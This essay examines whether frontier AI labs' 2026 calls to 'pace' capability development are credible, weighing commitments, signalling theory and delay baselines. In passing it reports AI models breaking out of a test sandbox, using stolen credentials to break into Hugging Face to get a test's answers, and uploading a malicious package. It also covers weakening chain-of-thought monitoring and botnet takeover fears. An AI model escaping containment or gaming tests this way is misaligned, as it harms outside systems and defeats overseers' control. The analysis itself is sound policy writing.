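# Are frontier AI labs' calls for pacing credible without a published development schedule?

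## What the labs are asking for and what they do not publish

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The labs that come up most in this debate are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies, and more than a thousand people who work at them, called for slower development of the most capable models, or for measures that would make a slowdown possible. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported delaying or pausing some of their own work.

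Most of the labs have settled on the word "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities improve without stopping development. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any lab is doing this, because none has published a full development schedule. Such a schedule would give dates for training runs, internal uses and releases, along with the computing power and staff assigned to each.

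### How a lab makes a model, and where it can slow down

Work starts well before any large training run. Researchers design improvements, write tests for them, build the infrastructure to try them at scale, hunt for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the winning ideas into what OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) terms a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. A lab can slow down here without touching a single run, simply by giving its researchers something else to do. Anthropic has done some of this: according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, it moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that push capabilities forward and onto alignment and related projects. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.)

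Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The lab repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a vast quantity of text. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this as one straightforward optimization step repeated on "a hard-to-imagine amount of compute". He adds that large runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. The obvious way to pace pretraining is to delay the start of a run, as Anthropic did in November when it postponed its next one to January.

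Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the lab sets the model tasks and rewards it for doing them well. OpenAI uses RL to train its reasoning models on their chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers, according to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Much alignment training also happens at this stage, usually with another AI grading the model's conduct against written principles. RL takes place in many separate environments (simulated settings where the model practises), so a lab can shut some down and leave others running. After security incidents in the summer, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for pre-release models for several weeks and then resumed most of them, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. OpenAI stopped RL on its latest models intended for deployment for about two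 weeks.

Testing comes next, although in practice labs test throughout. The results can delay every later stage. On 7 August OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments, after early evidence that the model might have "critical" hacking ability under the company's own safety framework. Labs can also pause the testing itself. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its pre-release models after the summer's incidents, but it is not obvious that this delayed the models at all. Pausing evaluations slows a lab down only if it waits for them to resume before releasing anything; otherwise the lab is just testing less.

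Outsiders can easily forget that lab staff often use a model before its public release, and that some models are never released. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work but that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company also said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release. Internal use can affect the pace of development because a model can help build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

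Release comes last and is the only stage the public reliably sees. A lab can delay the launch or release the model to a few customers first.

### Pacing, pauses and delays

A pause is a complete stop to a named activity, such as a training run, for some period, so its scope depends on the activity named. When OpenAI paused RL on certain models in July, some of its other research went on. The 2023 open letter that made "pause" a familiar word in AI politics was far broader. Its signatories, including Musk, wanted a six-month halt to frontier development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He still rejects a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) defines pacing as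 making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. A lab can therefore oppose a general pause and report several small ones without contradicting itself.

A delayed training run is also different from a delayed release, and the press has confused the two. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next model. Training had not begun, and customers kept access to everything already on sale. Yet Fortune ran Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), and CNN ran Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Readers of either headline would think Anthropic was withholding a finished model.

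When a lab delays a training run, the next jump in capability probably arrives later for its own staff as well as for customers. When it delays only a release, the model already exists, staff may be using it every day, and the lab's research can continue at full speed or even benefit from the model. A lab may also be forced to delay a release. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that this summer US officials made OpenAI postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Because pacing is deliberate, this delay doesn't count as pacing by OpenAI, even though it slowed public access to the model.

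### The calls of 2026

The main statements, in order:

- Early June: in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.
- 8 June: Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, set out OpenAI's hope for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.
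- 28 July: more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, a number that later rose to 1,386, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.
- 6 September: Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.
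- 12 September: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" while Musk wrote "Dario is right", both as quoted by Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*.
- October: Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, whose reporters doubted that the labs would find it easy to pace AI or to agree on how.
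- 22 November: Pachocki proposed that all labs measure progress by how well their pretrained models predict text, and published OpenAI's own figures, a step that KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) describes as a first.
- 30 November: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that would include speed limits, and announced the delayed pretraining run.

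Much of this is a request to somebody else. The July signatories asked Washington to help make slowing possible; they did not ask any company to slow down at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The usual explanation is competition, because a lab that slows alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each fears being the only one to do it. This difficulty is real, but it is also convenient, since a lab can call for pacing, sincerely or not, and carry on at full speed while it waits for the others.

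### The reasons the labs give

Amodei gave two reasons in September, and both turn up across the other statements.

AI now does a good part of the work of building AI. Carried far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors with less and less human work. People in the field use the term for both the process and its end point, so two statements can seem to disagree more than they do. In June, Anthropic used it for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote that "we are not there yet", even though Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. By September, Amodei was using it for the process and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry.

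The fear is that capabilities will rise faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the resulting systems. Pachocki's account offers some evidence for this. OpenAI has mainly relied on monitoring its models' chains of thought to check on them, and its own evaluations indicate that this is becoming less reliable. More capable models reason better about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

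OpenAI wants to be able to slow this process while also trying to bring it about, a tension Pachocki does not hide. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki argues that alignment is a hard research problem on which people will need AI's help, and that the world will need strong, aligned models to defend against dangerous ones. Someone who accepts that argument will want the labs to slow some kinds of work and speed up others, which is harder for outsiders to check than a general slowdown.

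The other reason is the run of security incidents over the summer. The worst involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, broke out of a closed test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's production systems. The target was the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running on the models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

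The economic damage was small, but Amodei is concerned about what a stronger, equally misaligned group of agents might have done. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Readers can take the incident seriously without accepting the date in that forecast. Amodei also argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in July, and one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to the public library of shared Python code. Meta reported similar trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

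The two reasons call for different kinds of slowing. A lab that has had a break-in can stop the affected training, fix its sandboxes and monitoring, and start again, so the pause has a natural end. A pause over recursive self-improvement has no such end point, because the worry is the rate of progress itself. Anthropic's delay in November fits the second kind better, since Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

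### What the labs publish and what they keep private

Labs publish a good deal. They sell or give away their models, so anyone can test them. With a major model they usually issue a system card, which describes how the model performs, how the lab tested it for dangers and, in outline, how the lab trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish safety frameworks (the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy), which tie stronger safeguards to higher levels of capability, and OpenAI has set dates for a few of its goals. Since September OpenAI has also published data on how much its researchers use AI agents and how its summer restrictions shifted computing between models. Publishing Pachocki's November figures put the company at some disadvantage, because it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", as Pachocki wrote in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with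 thanks to the company in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Nearly all of this describes what a lab has already done, or what it would do if some condition were met. The labs generally keep their plans private, including when the next run will start, how much compute it will get, and which models their staff are already using. OpenAI promises to remain open about its progress towards RSI while balancing that against "the need to protect security and proprietary information". Companies ordinarily keep secrets for both reasons, and neither implies bad faith.

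Still, outsiders learn what a lab keeps secret mostly by accident or when the lab chooses to tell them. The stronger of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the public heard of it because it had attacked another company. Anthropic had not published a schedule showing a pretraining run in November, so readers of Amodei's essay learned of the original date and its replacement at the same time.

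In August, outsiders would have underestimated a slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were sound enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reasonably interpreted this as a split between the two companies. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training and testing after its own incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anyone who had ranked the two labs by their public statements in mid-August would have overstated the difference between them.

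A claim that a lab has slowed compares the path it took with a baseline, the path it would otherwise have taken. Outsiders can see parts of the path it took, but the baseline exists only in the lab's internal plans, if anyone wrote it down. When a lab announces a delay, it supplies both the original date and the new one. Outsiders have no clear way to judge whether it has slowed if the original plan is private.

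## Working out what each statement commits a lab to

No event could contradict the statement "we need to pace the frontier". If OpenAI trained its next model in half the usual time, Altman could still say that pacing was necessary, and cite the speed as the reason. Anthropic, however, would break its commitment to a 14-day wait if one of its researchers set a new model to work on its successor on the tenth day. Anyone judging a lab's credibility should start with statements like this, which could turn out false.

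Six questions help identify what a statement commits a lab to: whom it binds, what quantity changes, what the change is measured against, when it starts, who can check, and what follows a breach. The table applies these questions to the main statements of 2026. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting, employee-like access inside a lab, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.

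| Statement | Whom it binds | What changes | Compared with | From when | Who can check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July staff statement | No company; it is a request to the US government | Tools for pacing | Having no such tools | No date | Anyone can see whether Washington acts | Nothing |
| Amodei's step 1: embedded evaluators | Anthropic; OpenAI promised to match it | Outsiders' access, not speed | Ordinary outside testing | At once, for Anthropic | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
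| Amodei's step 2: coordination among democracies | Nobody yet | Safety standards and the rate of progress | "Unchecked" progress | When labs agree and governments allow it | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Amodei's step 3: global coordination | Nobody yet | Unsettled | Unsettled | When governments agree | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Use of a new model in capabilities research | Immediate use | The end of each model's training | Anthropic's staff, perhaps its evaluators | Bad publicity |
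| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Every frontier company, if Congress acts | The same, for much stronger models | Immediate use | When a law takes effect | A government agency | Whatever the law provides |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Nobody until labs agree | The highest permitted capability, not speed | Human abilities | No date | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### The July staff statement

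Mowshowitz reprints the full letter, which is very short, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and they ask Washington to help build those tools. Every lab could have sped up the next day without contradicting the letter.

Mowshowitz thinks this restraint is a strength, because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, found the text decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it understated the danger. Both are probably right. The statement attracted so many signatures because it was vague, but that also makes it nearly useless for judging anyone's conduct.

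The companies' endorsements add almost no commitment, because neither company offered to change anything. OpenAI wrote that acceleration might become so high "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to the tools for doing so. Anthropic supported the petition and pointed to its own research on recursive self-improvement.

On 28 July one observer, Andrew Trask, compared the number of signatories with LinkedIn headcounts and calculated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. The shares were probably higher among senior people. This is decent evidence that many of the people building these systems are worried, but weak evidence of what their employers will do.

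Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed the statement and described the slowdown that most of the signatories Ball knows have in mind. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says progress would slow temporarily, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Amodei likewise expected that progress under pacing "will still seem fast". Both are comparing a paced future with an unrestrained one, so faster improvement in 2027 than in 2026 would not contradict either of them.

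### Amodei's three steps

Only the first of Amodei's three steps in September was a commitment by Anthropic. The company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to check whether it kept to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. At Anthropic, the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, along with SecureBio and Accenture, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

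This is a real commitment, but it doesn't require Anthropic to slow down. An evaluator could sit in the company's office and watch it develop models at full speed. Amodei calls the step key to verifying any pacing commitments, which seems right, but it can only serve that purpose once a lab has made such a commitment.

The other two steps would supply one. In step two, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In step three, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei named no limit for either step. Step two also needs legal protection, because competitors that agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let the labs talk about safety. Constantin notes that the EU has no equivalent to offer because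 it abolished individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

### The two waiting periods

Of the pacing promises in these statements, Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to being testable. Häggström (2026) quotes its terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days "after training" a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it in any research "aimed at" making later models more capable. Anthropic can use the model for safety research from the first day.

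Three phrases in this promise could cause trouble:

- "Advances the frontier" might refer to Anthropic's own best model or to the best model anywhere. If OpenAI is ahead, a new Claude could beat every earlier Claude without advancing the industry's frontier at all.
- "After training" starts the clock when training ends. Labs save copies of a model partway through training, and on a literal reading a researcher could put one of those to work earlier.
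- "Aimed at" makes the test depend on purpose. Amodei counts writing code to filter training data among the "mundane" uses of AI that labs have made for years, yet better data makes a better model. It isn't obvious whether that work has to wait.

The last of these is a general problem for pacing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their projects to escape it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss some capabilities work. Anthropic's wording is more likely to miss it, since a researcher could always have had some other aim. The company may well apply the wording strictly, but outsiders would have to rely on the embedded evaluators to tell them whether it does.

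The legal wait that Amodei proposes is longer, at "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. It would also cover fewer models, only those with "significantly greater capabilities". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure and the race with other labs. Häggström, a mathematician, objects more harshly that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that rivals will too. Amodei has left room to lengthen the 14 days over time.

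Häggström calculates that 14-day waits would cause a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days, supposing that Anthropic goes through six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI and that nothing happens during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the waits through a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might take off. They found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days and 60-day waits by 126. Each wait delays progress by less than its full length because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

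Neither figure should be taken as a measurement, but both are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. A wait that caused little delay could still be useful if the lab spent it testing the new model before trusting it to work on its successor. The testing would then need to be checked, but the 14-day promise covers only what Anthropic will refrain from doing, so it doesn't commit the lab to any testing.

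The wait is one part of the law that Amodei wants. To pace development more broadly, he proposed that Congress either limit the computing power that labs use for AI research or ban training and deploying new models until their safeguards have caught up. CyberScoop reports that Amodei prefers the ban, because it rewards a company for building safer technology, and that he suggests letting a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. These are the most forceful measures in any of the statements, but they won't bind any lab unless Congress passes them.

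### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, and labs would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

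The proposal is only loosely a commitment, because nobody has yet set the first threshold or decided who would judge whether a lab had reached it. It also concerns how far AI goes and says little about how fast, so a lab could race to the limit and then stop. Pachocki's proposal to track how well pretrained models predict text might eventually supply the missing quantity. For now, OpenAI's firmest commitment in these statements is still Altman's September promise to let evaluators in.

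### Why words alone may carry little information

A lab can gain from looking careful whether or not it is careful. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that rival companies become interested in a practice when they hear it is attracting recruits. This helps safety if the practice is real, but it also gives every lab a reason to exaggerate how careful it is.

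*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analyzes communication in such cases. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message that the receiver can't check and that has no direct consequences for the sender. Economists call this cheap talk. The sender can tell the truth if the two want the same thing. But if their interests differ, the receiver discounts what it hears, the sender exaggerates to make up for the discount, and only vague messages can still convey information, because precise claims are no longer believable.

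A standard version of their model shows how vague. Let a lab's true caution be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants its estimate to match the truth, while the lab wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount *b*. Suppose that the lab has two messages, "not very cautious" and "cautious", and switches between them at a cutoff *c*. The public's best estimate is then *c*/2 after the first message and (1 + *c*)/2 after the second. A lab exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between them, so the estimate it wants, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the two:

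*c* + *b* = (2*c* + 1)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and no other set of messages can convey more than these two. Once *b* reaches 1/4, the cutoff falls to zero, so every lab claims to be cautious and the public learns nothing.

With a cutoff of 0.3, "not very cautious" is the more informative message because it places the lab between 0 and 0.3, while "cautious" only places it between 0.3 and 1. Admissions therefore deserve more weight than flattering claims. But labs have several audiences, and what is an admission to a regulator may be a boast to an investor. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said this autumn it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

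### How costly each statement is

One way to make a message more credible than cheap talk is to accept a loss, or the risk of one, in sending it. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), described two ways governments do this. A government can sink costs by taking on an expense now, whatever happens later, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by ensuring that it will suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a threat in front of voters who would punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Either method is informative only if the loss would deter a bluffer.

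Staff risked little by signing the July statement because their employers endorsed it, and no one faces consequences if nothing comes of it.

Embedded outside evaluators constrain a lab to some extent. If they can publish what they find, the lab can't quietly break a promise they are there to check. How much this constrains the lab will depend on whether it can remove them and how much they can publish without its consent.

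The 14-day wait is a small sacrifice, since capabilities researchers must use a slightly worse model for two weeks. It binds Anthropic only loosely, because Amodei called it an experiment, and Anthropic could end an experiment without breaking a promise. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time, which would strengthen them.

Anthropic's delayed training run and its transfer of staff look like much larger sunk costs. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But investors didn't seem alarmed. Nolan reported that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. A share price can rise for many reasons, but a bluffer could easily send a signal that raises its own market value.

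Asking for a law commits a lab to very little while Congress is unlikely to pass one. The commitment grows as a law becomes more likely, and one has become more likely since November's elections, because the Democrats' leader in the House had already said that AI regulation would be a top priority for a new majority. A statutory wait would bind a lab more firmly than any pledge. It would also bind every rival, so a lab might want it for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Lobbying for a specific bill with a 60-day wait would be better evidence of commitment than an essay that suggests one.

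OpenAI's stated limits on superintelligence still don't commit it to anything. Altman said in September that shifting focus to safety would require a sacrifice and be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), but predicting a sacrifice doesn't bind OpenAI to make one. OpenAI's reported pauses are better evidence than its essays, if the company sacrificed as much as it appears to have.

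### Conditional promises and Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause

Some of the strongest-sounding promises are conditional. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Nobody can verify that yet, so the condition can't be met until someone builds the tools that the July signatories asked for. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Outsiders have no way to tell when that condition has been met, because it is a belief held inside the company.

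Anthropic once had a better conditional promise. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it would pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of the safeguards the policy required. Later versions set out capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. If Anthropic could provide neither those safeguards nor an adequate stopgap, it had to restrict the model and hold off training stronger ones. But a footnote in version 2 allowed the company to lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections and so put the world at serious risk.

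Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the general promise to stop. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. *TIME* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders judged both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If US labs are as close together as Amodei says, the first condition may seldom be met. The company replaced the old promise with regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals.

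Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that tests were too crude to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could provide some of the highest safeguards alone. These are serious reasons. If the least careful lab sets the pace, a pause by a more careful one could make things worse.

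Critics replied that Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and that a promise to pause is useful precisely when keeping it requires a sacrifice. I find this objection hard to answer. Chris Painter of METR had a different worry, telling *TIME* that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

 The company made its promise for a situation that it could foresee, and withdrew it as that situation approached.

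The revision also shows how little a public pledge constrains a lab. Anthropic drew criticism for it, and nine months later had what The Straits Times calls a record-breaking stock-market debut. The company does face a backlash, but not yet one that makes it hard to change its mind. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day of the debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

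OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The labs' promises may still be worth something. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account, in which the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Anthropic also rewrote its pledge publicly, which is much better than secretly breaking it.

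The new roadmap even contains the kind of commitment that is missing for pacing. In February Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that matched what the participants in its bug bounty could find together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. Anthropic graded its own work, which is a weakness, but the goal had an owner, a measure, a comparison and a deadline, and outsiders could have seen the company miss it. A lab that wanted outsiders to believe it was slowing down could write a pacing commitment in the same form.

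## Choosing the baseline for a slowdown

A pacing commitment has to name a baseline, because "slower" has no clear meaning without one, but labs seldom do so. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Much of that confusion comes from the missing baseline. Two people can agree on every date in a lab's development history and still disagree about whether it slowed down if they use different baselines.

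They also need to agree on what a slowdown delays. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies develop AIs above a specified capability level. This is a good definition because it covers models that are never released and is based on when a capability is reached. When a training run starts matters only to the extent that it changes when the capability is reached.

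### The lab's plan, its past trend and its rivals' pace

Comparing what a lab did with what it had planned shows whether it gave anything up, but outsiders see only fragments of such plans. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute to estimate how much later AI abilities would arrive if compute growth slowed. Those forecasts give a total for each year, but no dates for particular models. Forecasters who don't have a lab's plan can model a baseline instead. The AI Futures Project compares each policy it studies with a path modelled from its own researchers' median guesses, which is reasonable for comparing policies but can't show what any particular lab intended.

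Even a genuine plan is only a forecast. If a lab's training runs usually start four weeks late, only about two weeks of a six-week delay are deliberate.

Comparing a lab with its own past trend shows only whether new abilities are arriving faster or slower than before. Outsiders can estimate this fairly well from released models, but a lab can fall behind its trend for reasons unrelated to caution. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that bigger projects would take longer to get from launch to product, and that investors unsure of their returns would commit money in stages. A trend can also become outdated when progress speeds up. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, so a trend based on the previous two years would understate how fast an unrestrained lab could now go.

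Comparing a lab's pace with its rivals' shows whether it is losing ground, but outsiders can see only the rivals' releases, not their plans. This baseline also shifts whenever rivals change speed. Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini. Any lab that had kept a steady speed that week would have looked slower beside Google. And if all the labs slowed down together, as Amodei would like, the comparison would show no slowdown.

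A lab's slowdown can also slow its rivals. The AI Futures Project points out that if US companies held back, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The US lead would then shrink by less than the US labs had slowed, so anyone using Chinese progress as the baseline would underestimate the slowdown.

### Why an unknown plan leaves only a range

A delay is the actual date minus the planned date. If outsiders know only that the planned date fell somewhere between an earliest and a latest possibility, they can work out only a range:

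- smallest delay = actual date − latest possible planned date
- largest delay = actual date − earliest possible planned date

Suppose a training run starts in week 30, and outsiders can establish only that the lab meant to start it between week 22 and week 30. The delay could be anything from zero to eight weeks. If the lab claimed a six-week delay, that would fit what outsiders know, but so would a claim of one week or seven. A more precise date for the actual start wouldn't narrow the range, because the uncertainty is about the planned start.

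Public announcements often name months rather than exact dates. A move "from November to January" could mean less than five weeks (30 November to 1 January) or as many as thirteen (1 November to 31 January). Anthropic's "at least six weeks" raises the minimum to six weeks for readers who trust the company, but those who don't have to allow for no delay at all. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on later training, as part of a natural cycle. The two dates can't rule that out, so readers need other evidence.

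### Shifts and changes of rate

A delay can be a one-time shift, which pushes back everything after it by the same amount, or a change of rate, which makes every step take longer. If a lab plans *n* generations of models at *T* weeks each, a single delay of *d* weeks makes the total *nT* + *d* weeks, while a delay of *d* weeks in every generation makes it *n*(*T* + *d*).

Take an invented lab that brings out a new model every 26 weeks and gains 10 points each time on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmark results. It delays one model by six weeks. That cycle takes 32 weeks, so the lab's speed falls from 0.385 points a week to 0.313, which is about 19% slower. (The cycle is also 23% longer. Both figures are correct, and a lab's press office can choose between them.)

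A single six-week delay looks much smaller over four generations. The lab takes 110 weeks instead of 104, so its average speed drops by only about 5%. If it added six weeks to every cycle, it would take 128 weeks and stay 19% slower for as long as it kept doing so.

Even if the lab really does delay a single model by six weeks, it may make up the lost time. Its researchers keep working during the delay, and they may have the next model's improvements ready early. If they cut the next cycle to 20 weeks, the lab will have two new models after 52 weeks, as it first planned. They could instead put the extra research into the delayed model. If that model gained 12.3 points instead of 10, it would land on the lab's old trend line the day it came out.

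Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's model results for a delay like Anthropic's. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland suspects is slightly too low. If Anthropic maintains its 14-day wait while AI takes over the work, that delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

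A continuous restriction could do far more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a runaway period of AI improving AI) by a year.

These estimates all come from one group and depend heavily on its model, and the group's members think the labs should go much slower. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number of days. But the order is plausible for the same reason as in the invented lab: a company can make up for one late start, but a restriction that applies every week keeps delaying it.

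### Slower than planned and faster than before

Now suppose AI takes over more of the invented lab's research, and its planned cycle drops from 26 weeks to 13. The lab adds six weeks of delay and releases its next model after 19 weeks. Its rivals have similar help from AI and take 16 weeks. Every lab still gains 10 points per model.

| Baseline | Cycle | Points a week | The lab, at 0.53 points a week, is |
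|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plan | 13 weeks | 0.77 | 32% slower |
| Its past trend | 26 weeks | 0.38 | 37% faster |
| Its rivals' pace | 16 weeks | 0.63 | 16% slower |

The lab's chief executive can truthfully say that the lab slowed down while a critic truthfully says that it sped up. They can agree on all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions because they are comparing the lab's pace with different baselines.

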